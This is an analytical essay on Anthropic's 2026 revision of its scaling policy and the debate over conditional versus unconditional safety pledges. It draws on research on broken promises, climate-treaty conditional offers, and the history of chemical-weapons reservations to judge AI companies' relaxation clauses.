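Several prominent critics agreed that Anthropic had to drop its old pledge. Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable given what Anthropic is trying to do, and said the company should never have published it. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but that people should still hold the company accountable, because accountability for broken promises has good consequences of its own. Thezvi also considers the change a broken promise, but he thinks breaking the commitments openly shows more integrity than breaking them silently later or rewriting the policy just before a release. He reports that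 almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would.

Hubinger replied that he had only explained where the policy's lines were and had never said that Anthropic would not move them. That is literally true, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and a company that can move a line whenever it gets close has not answered that question. Hubinger now thinks people should have less confidence in the original plan, which depended on governments turning such policies into law.

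Other critics focused on what Anthropic had gained from the misunderstanding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. He asked when Anthropic had decided that the commitments depended on a favorable environment. Thomas answered that there was no single moment, but that many staff could follow early discussions of something like the new policy from January 2025. Outsiders therefore learned of the possible change more than a year after many insiders, and in the meantime Anthropic published two more versions containing the old pledge.

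It is unclear how many people were harmed by relying on the earlier commitment. Some critics say friends of theirs chose careers because of it. Karnofsky, who led the revision, accepts that there is probably some truth in this but is surprised by how few specific examples he has seen.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to pause for any model, which gave outsiders time to adjust. But it still broke its promise to those who had relied on the pledge, because such a promise is meant to hold when circumstances turn unfavorable.

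### Whether the pledge distorted judgments of risk

Karnofsky's most important argument for the change is that the old pledge created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Under the old policy, people generally expected the next danger thresholds to require protection from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have hurt the company badly and, in his view, done the public little good.

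This testimony comes from an insider who had spent a year pressing for the revision and had good reason to emphasize the old policy's faults. He also says only that he felt the pressure, and does not think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky's account has little independent support. Thomas also says that the original approach distorted incentives and beliefs, but he works for Anthropic too. Williams and Freund report the argument without adding observations of their own. Among outsiders, thezvi comes closest to offering some. He thinks that Anthropic changed its requirements somewhat when they became inconvenient, and that by the release of its model Opus 4.6 it was mostly proceeding whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. His impression fits Karnofsky's account, but Anthropic could also have acted this way because it was in a hurry.

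The rules make the pressure easy to believe. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic gave its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold. If they could not show that it was, the company had to treat the model as dangerous. The same two people would have had to explain a pause to investors.

One episode counts against the claim that a promise generally biases a company's judgment. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of misuse was low. Admitting this was burdensome, but the company did so under the old pledge. Karnofsky credits the pledge with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons. This required many teams to cooperate, and he doubts they would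 have without a public goal. But engineers could meet the level 3 requirements without stopping work on new models. The evidence therefore fits a narrower claim, that a promise biases a company's judgment when the company can keep it only by pausing.

Williams and Freund explain that the revised policy's threshold for automated AI research closely follows the more severe of the old policy's two research thresholds. If Karnofsky is right about what the old policy required, a finding that a model had met that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to stop. The finding has much smaller consequences under the new policy, so his argument implies that the company should be more willing to make it. Such a finding would not be enough to confirm his argument, because more capable models would make it more likely under either policy.

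If the pressure is real, a conditional promise is only one way to relieve it. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let an independent evaluator decide when a model crossed a threshold. A condition can also create a new bias. Williams and Freund warn that a company relying on its escape clause has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot. OpenAI's clause creates a similar incentive to underestimate a rival's safeguards.

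### What people resent about a broken promise

The value of an unconditional promise depends partly on the penalty for breaking it. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz measured a similar penalty for presidents by asking Americans to judge a president's response to a foreign invasion. The president stayed out in both versions of the scenario, but in one he had first threatened to intervene. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat.

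A good explanation reduces this penalty. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), found that a president lost considerably less support if he said that new information had changed his mind. Bowman gives this kind of explanation when he says that Anthropic had misjudged the political environment. Karnofsky's explanation fits less well, because he says that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by 2026 and that the revision mainly corrected flaws in the policy's design. An audience might reasonably ask why Anthropic didn't correct those flaws sooner.

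These experiments used imaginary crises, and voters can punish a president in ways that the public cannot punish a software company. Still, the results suggest that a public pledge has some effect because it makes retreat embarrassing, and that the effect is weaker if the company has a respectable explanation ready.

Trust may also recover more easily from bad behavior than from deception. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow tested this in *Promises and Lies* (2006) with a game in which participants could entrust money to a partner over several rounds. The partner kept all of it at first and later behaved well. Participants who had only been treated badly came to trust the partner again, but those who had also been deceived never fully did, even after an apology, a promise to change and a run of fair rounds. The promise sped up recovery in general, but helped less after deception.

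A company that lowers its safeguards under a clause it published years earlier may anger people, but it hasn't misled them. If it had promised unconditionally to keep them, it will look deceptive, especially if its leaders never expected to keep the promise. The argument between Habryka and Hubinger over what employees meant in 2023 therefore affects how long the damage to Anthropic will last. Some of that damage is already visible: when Kaplan said that Anthropic was "committed" to doing as well as its competitors if they all behaved responsibly, thezvi told the company to stop using the word, and Habryka suggested "intending" instead.

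Research on hypocrisy supports the same conclusion. Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. By condemning a misdeed, a hypocrite leads others to assume that he avoids it himself, and so gains a reputation he has not earned. In their experiments, participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own conduct. But they did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned something and admitted doing it too. Admitting to an unrelated misdeed instead did not help.

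This matches the reaction to Anthropic quite well. Critics objected less to the chance that the company might fall short of its principles than to the years of goodwill it had received for seeming firmer than it was. Since February 2026 it has been closer to an honest hypocrite, because it recommends strict safeguards to everyone and admits that it may not adopt them alone. In the experiments, though, the honest hypocrites admitted their behavior at the same time as they condemned it. Anthropic's admission came more than two years later. It can prevent further false impressions, but the company keeps the staff and goodwill it gained from the earlier false impression.

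### When a doubtful promise is still worth making

A simple calculation shows how likely a company must be to keep an unconditional promise for the public to prefer it to a conditional one. Suppose the public gains 10 if the company holds back under pressure as it promised, and loses 4 if it breaks its word. Suppose also that a conditional promise does no harm but achieves nothing either, so it is worth 0. If the chance that the company keeps the unconditional promise is *p*, that promise is worth

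10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 4

The unconditional promise is worth more than 0 when *p* is above 4/14, or about 29%. The public can therefore be better off with a promise that the company will probably break. If the conditional wording weakens the norm among other developers and so lowers the public's payoff by 2, the unconditional promise only has to be worth more than −2, and the threshold falls to 2/14, or about 14%.

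Critics could stop there, but Karnofsky's argument adds a cost on the other side. Suppose the unconditional promise distorts the company's risk assessments, at a cost of 3. The pressure to break the promise may also never come, in which case nobody gains the 10 or loses the 4, while the costs of weaker norms and distorted assessments arise anyway. The table shows the chance of keeping the promise above which the public should prefer the unconditional version:

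| Side effects | Pressure is certain to come | Pressure comes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 29% |
| The conditional wording costs 2 | 14% | 0% |
| The unconditional promise costs 3 | 50% | 71% |
| Both | 36% | 43% |

The two sides could agree on how likely Anthropic was to pause and still disagree about the pledge. If pressure may never come and the conditional wording does harm, an unconditional promise is better even if it would almost certainly break under pressure, because stating the condition damages the norm for an exception the company may never need. If the promise distorts assessments and the conditional wording does no harm, the company should promise only when it is fairly sure it will keep its word.

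The calculation also assumes that a company with a conditional promise never holds back under pressure. If it held back one time in five anyway, the conditional promise would be worth 2, and the threshold, assuming no side effects, would rise from 29% to 43%. None of this justifies a company in making a promise it expects to break, which would be deceptive even if the public came out ahead on average.

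Nobody has measured these quantities, though some would be easier to estimate than others. The chance of keeping a promise depends heavily on what it demands. Anthropic could build its biological filters while continuing to train new models, so it was always likely to keep that part of the policy, which it has since made unconditional. Promising to pause if it couldn't stop state-backed thieves was much riskier. Habryka had told employees for years that such security was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. An outsider choosing between these forecasts could have asked whether Anthropic was managing its finances to survive a pause, as it had promised in 2023.

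The value of keeping the promise is even more disputed. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky thinks that in the present political climate it would have made the company look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. If he is right, the 10 in the calculation could be close to zero or negative, in which case the promise would not be worth making however likely it was to be kept. Settling this would require knowing how governments and competitors respond when a leading developer stops, and by early 2026 none had stopped for long enough to provide an example.

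Researchers could estimate the harm from a broken promise by asking regulators, employees and rival companies how much they trust a developer's other commitments before and after it breaks one. The harm from conditional wording is harder to isolate. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, many of them modeled on it. If several of these companies weakened their policies after February 2026 and cited Anthropic's example, that would suggest real harm, though some of them might have weakened their policies anyway.

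### Whether honesty about a low standard lowers it

A restaurant could post a sign saying it will stop refrigerating its meat properly if the restaurant next door stops. The sign is honest, and customers can eat elsewhere. But the sign doesn't make the meat any safer, and every other restaurant on the street can read it too. Critics of Anthropic's revision similarly object that openly announcing a low standard still lowers the standard.

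Describing conduct honestly doesn't justify it. But when a company revises a policy, it decides separately how much to promise and how openly to state the conditions. Anthropic changed both at once, so the effects of promising less can easily be mistaken for effects of its candor. As Williams and Freund put it, the old policy started from strong future safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The new one starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do so or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic could have kept the old starting point and moved the exception from the footnote to the first page.

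The company could also have promised more without making commitments it might be unable to keep. Williams and Freund suggest setting a minimum staff or budget for the Roadmap's goals, and requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. These commitments would be fairly cheap and wouldn't depend on what competitors do.

Despite these reservations, Williams and Freund prefer what Anthropic did to two alternatives. In both, the company would have kept the pledge. It could then have paused when necessary and fallen behind, or used the escape clause when the time came, with an incentive to play down its own risk. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the revision but changed their minds, largely because of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. They had also never thought a pause was likely, so they saw less to lose than readers who had believed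 the pledge.

Openness can protect a standard if the company keeps publishing it and admits to not meeting it. Anthropic still publishes what it thinks every developer should do, so anyone can compare its conduct with its recommendations. Readers couldn't make that comparison if a company quietly deleted the stricter safeguards. But when a company openly fails to meet a standard, readers may conclude that the standard is optional. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return.

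The admission may also draw no reaction. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on transparent reporting, but feared a "frog-boiling" effect in which danger rises gradually and no single event sets off an alarm. METR had intended its escape clause to set off an alarm by requiring a public admission of danger. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies, now thinks this was unrealistic, because the evidence will probably stay unclear for a long time. More than nine months after activating its level 3 protections, and after paying for a large randomized trial, Anthropic could not show whether the risk was low or high. Under the new policy, Anthropic could report an unacceptable risk and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would attract nearly as much attention as a pause.

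A company that says it can't act alone has more reason to demand rules that bind everyone. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave safety to the companies, and Anthropic says it wants governments or other third parties to oversee all frontier developers. But Williams and Freund find that Anthropic has pushed for stronger regulation less than its own argument implies it should, and thezvi complains that its leaders have rarely spoken publicly about the situation with the urgency it deserves.

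Anthropic would have lost less credibility by being honest about the condition in 2023, before anyone had relied on the pledge. Thezvi argues that stating it openly would also have given other developers more reason to follow, because they would have known that Anthropic's restraint depended on theirs. But it is just as possible that they would have copied the condition and promised less. The apparently firm policy helped persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and legislators in California and New York later required large developers to have one. If an openly conditional policy would have achieved less, part of that progress came from a misunderstanding that Anthropic did little to correct.

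## Whether stated conditions deter rivals, and what they did to earlier norms

A rival may decide not to defect if it knows a company would respond by lowering its own safeguards, and defenders of relaxation clauses hope for this effect. Governments have relied on the same kind of threat, most openly under the treaty that banned poison gas in war.

### What a threat needs to work

The threat deters a rival only if the rival can see the condition, believes the company will act on it, and expects to lose more from the response than it gains by defecting. Let *G* be the rival's gain from defecting while everyone else holds back, *L* its loss once the company responds, and *p* the chance it gives to a response. The threat works if

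*p* × *L* > *G*

In an invented example, skipping safeguards gives a rival a four-month lead worth 10. If the company then relaxes its own safeguards, it catches up and the rival's gain falls by 6. The rival is still 4 ahead even if the response is certain, so the threat doesn't deter it. Now suppose the rival also counts having two unprotected models in the world, instead of one, as a loss of 8. *L* rises from 6 to 14, and the threat works if the rival thinks a response is more than about 71% likely (10/14). OpenAI's hedged wording may well lead a rival to put the chance lower than that.

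A threat to match rivals that relax their safeguards works best on those that already care about safety, and they are the least likely to relax them first. A rival willing to race may not mind the response. It probably expected others to race anyway, and once they relax their safeguards, it no longer stands out as careless.

The limit on added risk in OpenAI's clause further weakens it as a threat. A rival that believes OpenAI will respect the limit has no extra danger to fear, so *L* falls back to 6. To make the threat more frightening, OpenAI would have to drop the limit, which protects the public.

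A matching clause works by reassurance rather than threat, on a rival that would like to be careful but fears being careful alone. Suppose strict safeguards are worth 10 to such a rival if the company has them too and 0 if it doesn't, while going without them is worth 6 either way. The rival will adopt them if it is more than 60% sure that the company will. A believable promise to match could raise its confidence from 50% to 70% and so lead it to adopt them. The promise is less useful when it depends on every competitor adopting strict safeguards, as Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors does. If each of four competitors is 90% likely to adopt them, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only about 66%.

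### Conditional promises in the laboratory

Economists have designed games in which conditional promises work very well. In one, described in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), each player states how many people must contribute to a common project before he or she will contribute too. An earlier working paper, *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015), details the experiment, in which 195 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round a player had 10 points to keep or contribute, and each contribution gave 6 points to every member of the group.

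In the ordinary version, each player chose whether to contribute. In the conditional version, a player could choose to contribute unconditionally, not at all, or only if at least one, two, three or four others did. A computer then found the largest set of contributors that satisfied everyone's conditions, and those players contributed automatically. For example, if three players each required two other contributors, a fourth required four and the fifth refused, the first three would contribute.

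The conditions change what a player gains by backing out. When all five contribute, each earns 30 points. Under the ordinary rules, a player who withdraws keeps her 10 points and still collects 24 from the others, so she earns 34. If all five have said they will contribute only when the other four do, her withdrawal cancels every contribution and she earns 10.

Contributions were similar in the two versions at first and then diverged. Over the last ten rounds, 93% of players contributed in the conditional version and 60% in the ordinary one. In another treatment, some players gained nothing from the project, and the others did not know which players these were. Among players who did gain, the rates were 81% and 53%, although cooperation in the conditional version broke down in several groups near the end. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann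 and Sofianos, 2019) extended the game to contributions of any size and again found that conditions raised contributions.

A stable group could still include a free rider. If four players each contributed only on condition that three others did, they would earn 24 points each, while a fifth who contributed nothing would earn 34. The four would accept this because each would earn only 10 if any of them withdrew. AI developers would find a free rider harder to accept, since one unprotected model may be enough to endanger the public.

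Reischmann (2015), in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, points out that nobody has to force players to take part. But the game does need a computer that reads all the conditions at once, picks the most cooperative result they allow and carries it out. In the example of the five developers, the first holds back whatever the others do, and the rest require one, two, three and four others to hold back. Restraint by all five is then the only outcome that fits everyone's policy. If the first developer announced that it would now hold back only if all four others did, the computer would still select restraint by all five, because that satisfies every condition. Without the computer, the five policies would fit equally well with an outcome in which nobody holds back because nobody else does. One developer's unconditional promise had ruled that outcome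 out.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) studied what people should negotiate about in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*. Players in groups of four had different amounts of money and different interests in a common project. Some groups negotiated over individual pledges, as countries did for the Paris climate agreement. Others negotiated over a package that set a separate contribution for each player and that everyone had to accept. In the remaining groups, each player proposed one minimum for all participants, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone who had joined the talks. The table shows the results as percentages of the contribution that would have been best for the group.

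| Subject of the negotiation | Contributed, with enforcement | Promised, without enforcement | Contributed, without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| A package with a separate figure for each player | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 78% | 52% |

Proposing a high minimum is safe because no player has to give more than the lowest amount anyone proposed. A single number is also easier to agree on. With enforcement available, only 43% of the negotiations over a package reached agreement. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four players identical interests, so that equal shares were the obvious solution, negotiating over a package worked as well as negotiating over a minimum.

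Safety frameworks resemble the experiment's unenforced individual pledges, where players promised nearly twice what they delivered. Anthropic's plan to match its competitors' overall risk reduction depends on comparing very different kinds of protection, which is closer to negotiating a package of commitments than a shared minimum. A shared minimum might be a single test that an outside body runs on every model before release, but a reluctant participant can reduce it to almost nothing. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest starting with a club of willing countries, and they warn against assuming that laboratory results will carry over to real negotiations.

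The effect of a conditional promise also depends on who makes it. *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) reports on a game with one leader and three followers. The leader's conditional promise could increase the followers' contributions if it was credible and keeping it made a substantial difference to them. Neither the promise's credibility nor the size of that difference had a significant effect when the leader stood to gain disproportionately from the group's efforts. Rivals may see a leading AI company in that position, since it would keep its lead if everyone slowed down.

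### The European Union's conditional offer

In 2007 the European Union decided to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever others did, and by 30% if other countries made comparable efforts. It kept both figures after the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009. Insurance Journal's *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (2010) quotes a draft of the EU's letter to the United Nations, which made the 30% cut depend on comparable cuts by other developed countries and adequate contributions by developing ones. According to EUobserver, some member states had wanted to cut by 30% whatever others did, or to withdraw the offer. The diplomats who kept it hoped to regain the EU's leadership on climate.

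The condition was never met. The Copenhagen summit produced no new international agreement for 2020, so the Union kept its 20% target, as Climate Policy Info Hub explains.

Underdal and colleagues (2012) help explain why the offer had so little leverage. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, they estimated how a cut by one major emitter would affect the others' costs. Any such cut makes it cheaper for the others to act and so widens the range of deals they might accept, but the savings seemed too small to change policy significantly. Domestic politics made a change even less likely by giving extra weight to powerful groups that stood to lose from it. An AI company's offer could fail for the same reason if a rival's investors would lose more from delay than they would gain from the company's restraint.

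The offer worked like a matching clause, with a fixed minimum and a promise to do more if others did. The Union kept to its 20% minimum when others disappointed it. But the condition may have given it an excuse for doing too little. CAN Europe's *Europe's -20% emissions target is far too weak* (2009), a briefing by a network of climate campaigners, claimed that the 20% cut required virtually no effort and that a deeper one would save money. If so, the Union had good reason to make the deeper cut without waiting for others.

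Conditional offers also seem to do little to win over the public in other countries. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, surveyed more than 10,000 people in countries with high emissions. Respondents read about hypothetical pledges by a foreign country, then said how much their own country should cut emissions. Unconditional pledges slightly raised the cuts respondents wanted, but only when the pledges went further than respondents already wanted. Conditional pledges had no detectable effect. In a second experiment, respondents were less willing to support financial help for poorer countries that combined conditional pledges with weak unconditional ones, perhaps because those countries seemed less serious.

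Aklin and colleagues also describe earlier work by Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz in 26 countries. People wanted more ambitious policies when other countries did more, but showed little sign of wanting less ambitious ones when others fell short. If AI developers' staff or customers feel the same way, a company will find more support for matching a careful rival than for following a careless one.

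### The right to answer gas with gas

Governments openly stated conditions on their restraint over chemical weapons, kept those conditions for decades and eventually dropped them. After gas killed around 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, the parties to the Geneva Protocol of 1925 agreed not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons against one another in war, though they could still make and store them.

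Many parties reserved the right to retaliate. France ratified the Protocol in 1926 but declared that it was bound only towards other parties, and would no longer be bound towards an enemy whose forces or allies broke the ban. The Soviet Union and Britain made similar reservations. These governments had in effect promised only not to use gas first, and they kept stocks of it to retaliate.

The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. President Roosevelt nevertheless stated much the same condition on 8 June 1943. He said the country would "under no circumstances" use such weapons "unless they are first used by our enemies", and that it would answer any Axis gas attack with the fullest possible retaliation.

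His warning met all three requirements for deterrence. The German government could hear it, the Allies had the gas and the aircraft to deliver it, and German cities were within range. Germany may have overestimated the danger. It had developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but the chemist Otto Ambros later testified that he had told Hitler the Allies could probably make them too.

Gas was largely absent from the European battlefields of the Second World War, but preparations to retaliate with it still led to deaths. In December 1943, German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas for use in retaliation. The gas killed dozens of people. The restraint also applied only to the battlefield. In the same years, Germany murdered millions of people in its camps, a large share of them with gas.

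### Fear, military culture or taboo

Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation for the restraint, and some documents support it. In July 1944, Churchill asked his military staff to assess dispassionately whether using poison gas would help Britain, and dismissed moral objections. They advised against it, partly because they expected Germany to retaliate with gas.

But fear of retaliation did not always preserve restraint. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares the use of gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Britain and Germany began the war with some restraint in all three, and each could expect the other to retaliate. Restraint at sea and in the air soon collapsed, but restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributes the difference to military culture, an organization's beliefs about how it should fight. German submarine officers had built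 their plans around sinking merchant ships, and British air force officers believed in strategic bombing. Neither country's army had much use for gas, which slowed an advance and burdened the troops using it, so few officers pressed to use it.

Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), asks why people treated gas differently from high explosives and fire, which also killed in terrible ways. Nobody considered dropping the first bomb a comparable breach. Price traces the distinction to moral and legal condemnation that began before the First World War, when an international declaration of 1899 banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. In his account, the taboo helped make deterrence possible because both sides recognized the first use of gas as a momentous step that would call for a response.

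The Pacific war fits Price's account better than a simple theory of deterrence. By 1945 Japan could hardly have retaliated against the United States, and gas might have saved American lives in the fighting for fortified islands, yet American forces did not use it. Roosevelt's dislike of gas and the army's limited preparations probably mattered, so this case alone does not establish a taboo.

The three explanations are more compatible than their advocates sometimes suggest. Fear of retaliation discouraged leaders like Churchill who felt no taboo against gas, and military culture meant that their officers rarely argued for using it. The stated condition contributed by adding to the fear of retaliation, but it cannot have been enough, since an equally plain prospect of retaliation failed to protect cities from bombing. For AI companies, the closest equivalent of Legro's military culture is what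 engineers and managers want to do before anyone consults the framework. Staff who believe in rapid release are in a similar position to the submarine officers.

### Victims who could not retaliate

A promise that depends on fear of retaliation does little for people who cannot retaliate. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. Ethiopia had no gas and almost no aircraft. Italy justified the attacks partly by claiming a right to punish Ethiopian atrocities, including the killing of a captured airman. Japan, which had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, used gas in China.

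Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983 to 1988, and in March 1988 killed thousands of Kurds in Halabja. Iran was a party to the Protocol and had little or no ability to retaliate in kind when the attacks began. In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that Iraq had used chemical weapons but said Iran had used them first. In 1931 Iraq had reserved the right to retaliate, so his claim, if true, would have released it from the ban. United Nations investigators had repeatedly confirmed Iraqi attacks and had found no comparable evidence against Iran. Critics expect AI companies to act as Aziz did, by judging a rival's conduct in their own favor and then invoking the condition.

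It is tempting to blame the reservations for these attacks, but the wording of a country's promise is a poor guide to its conduct:

| Country and war | Its promise about gas | Could the other side retaliate in kind? | Used gas in battle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Ratified without a reservation | No | Yes |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Signed but did not ratify | Hardly | Yes |
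| Britain against Germany, 1939–45 | Ratified with a right to retaliate | Yes | No |
| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Ratified without a reservation | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | A presidential pledge not to use gas first | Hardly, by 1945 | No |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Joined with a right to retaliate | Hardly, at first | Yes |

The other side's ability to retaliate predicts a country's conduct better than whether its promise included a reservation, though the United States is an exception. Italy broke its promise even though it had attached no reservation, while Britain attached one and still kept its promise. Six cases chosen for their prominence can't settle the matter, but they suggest that Ethiopia would have been no safer if Britain and France had ratified without reservations, because it needed someone willing to punish Italy. The League of Nations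 imposed sanctions over the invasion but left out oil, and lifted them in 1936.

Governments eventually made the ban unconditional. In May 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up the use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once a new treaty took effect. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in 1997, promise "never under any circumstances" to use such weapons. They must also destroy their stocks and admit inspectors, and the treaty allows no reservations to its articles. It also provides for helping a party that suffers a chemical attack, so weak countries have something to rely on besides weapons of their own.

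Defenders of conditional restraint can fairly cite this history. Nearly seventy years of conditional promises did not prevent governments from agreeing on an unconditional rule, and Italy's and Iraq's violations did not make gas an ordinary weapon. The reservations may even have helped, if France and Britain would otherwise have stayed out of the treaty. Nobody can test this, but the American failure to ratify shows that even a weak treaty was hard to get accepted.

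Critics can reply that the delay harmed the weak. Governments that held gas for retaliation had less reason to demand its abolition, and the ban restrained the strong mainly in their dealings with each other. This reply is persuasive about the stockpiles and the missing inspections, but less persuasive about the conditional wording, because an unconditional ban hasn't fully protected the weak either. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its government had used sarin against the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

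### Reprisals and reciprocity

The laws of war allow a narrower response to a violation, called a reprisal, in which a country commits a normally illegal act to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Under the customary rules, the country must first try other means and give a warning. Its leaders must authorize the reprisal, keep it in proportion to the original violation and end it when the enemy complies again.

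A Geneva Protocol reservation had none of these limits. Once an enemy used gas, the promise towards that enemy lapsed. OpenAI's relaxation clause falls between the two. It limits how far the company may go, but its four conditions do not require OpenAI to warn the rival first or to restore its safeguards once the rival has improved. Adding those two duties would make the clause a better deterrent, because the rival would have a chance to avoid the response and a reason to correct its mistake.

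Governments banned reprisals against prisoners of war in 1929 and against civilians in enemy hands in 1949. A 1977 treaty extended the ban to reprisal attacks on any civilians, though Britain reserved a limited right to use them in response to serious violations. The reasoning was that a prisoner should not suffer for what his government has done. But Watts (2009) argues in *Reciprocity and the Law of War* that, contrary to the common view, reciprocity still strongly influences how states interpret and apply the law.

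Statistical evidence supports the same conclusion. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) found a mixed record of compliance. When both sides in a war had ratified the relevant treaty, each side's conduct depended more closely on the other's. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) explains the underlying idea that international law works only as far as the parties can enforce it on themselves.

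Morrow's later book, *Order within anarchy*, adds that joint ratification improves compliance as well as reciprocity, and that violations tend to occur early in a war. The early violations suggest that some governments never meant to comply or stopped complying when first tested. If mutual retaliation usually wore restraint down gradually, we would expect many violations to come late. These governments resemble the AI companies that Karnofsky thinks would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

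Public opinion may be one reason democracies behave differently. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to obey the laws of war. His results give qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the other side to do the same.

These findings favor rules that both sides have publicly accepted. AI developers' frameworks are not such rules, because each company writes its own. When a company accuses a rival of inadequate safeguards, the rival can truthfully answer that it never agreed to that standard. Iran, by contrast, could point to a text that Iraq had accepted. The division between democracies and other governments is harder to apply to companies. They have no voters, but a company whose employees and directors can punish a broken promise may resemble a democracy more than a company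 whose founder controls everything does.

### Where the comparison with AI companies breaks down

Retaliation with gas would have fallen on the country that used it first. A company that relaxes its filters against biological misuse in response to a rival mainly endangers people who work for neither company. In this respect, a clause allowing such a response resembles a reprisal against civilians, because it threatens the rival with too little harm to deter it and puts everyone else at too much risk.

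The French reservation also released France from its duty of restraint only towards the offending enemy and its allies. But a developer cannot relax a public model's filters for one competitor alone, because the change applies to every user.

Armies also had less to gain from breaking their restraint than AI companies do. Soldiers on both sides had gas masks by 1939, so a surprise gas attack would have brought a brief advantage at best, and many officers disliked using gas. An AI company that releases a model four months early may win customers it can keep for years, and many of its staff will be eager to release it.

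Gas attacks leave injured people whom doctors can examine, as United Nations investigators did in Iran. A missing AI safeguard may leave no visible trace until someone exploits it, and a company can relax its internal controls without outsiders knowing. Governments gave up the right to retaliate when they had agreed on inspections to replace it. No inspectorate has comparable powers over all AI developers, so a company that drops its relaxation clause today would have to trust its rivals or accept that some may be cheating.

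## How AI companies behaved after publishing such clauses

OpenAI published its relaxation clause in April 2025, so more than a year and a half of company conduct can now be compared with the predictions. If announcing conditional restraint erodes the norm, other developers should have adopted similar clauses, some companies should have used them, and a company should rarely have shown restraint alone when it hurt its business. If the clauses only describe what companies would do anyway, restraint should have depended on accidents, public opinion and money, whatever the frameworks contained. If the clauses work as a deterrent, as some defenders hope, companies should have made fewer careless releases and matched their rivals' safeguards more often.

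Up to early December 2026, some written commitments became looser while OpenAI and Anthropic became more cautious in practice.

### How far conditional wording spread

Other companies had made their safeguards depend on competitors before OpenAI did. Anthropic added its competitor clause in October 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned in the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This warning is vaguer than OpenAI's clause because it includes no trigger, standard of proof or lower limit.

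Other frameworks from the same month defined danger in ways that depend on what rivals release. Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model offering only what another already offers might not reach it. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon measured help with weapons against publicly available research and tools. A company using such a baseline may not need a relaxation clause, since a rival's careless release can raise the baseline and reduce what the company has to do. OpenAI prevents this for biological weapons by using a fixed comparison with the tools of 2021.

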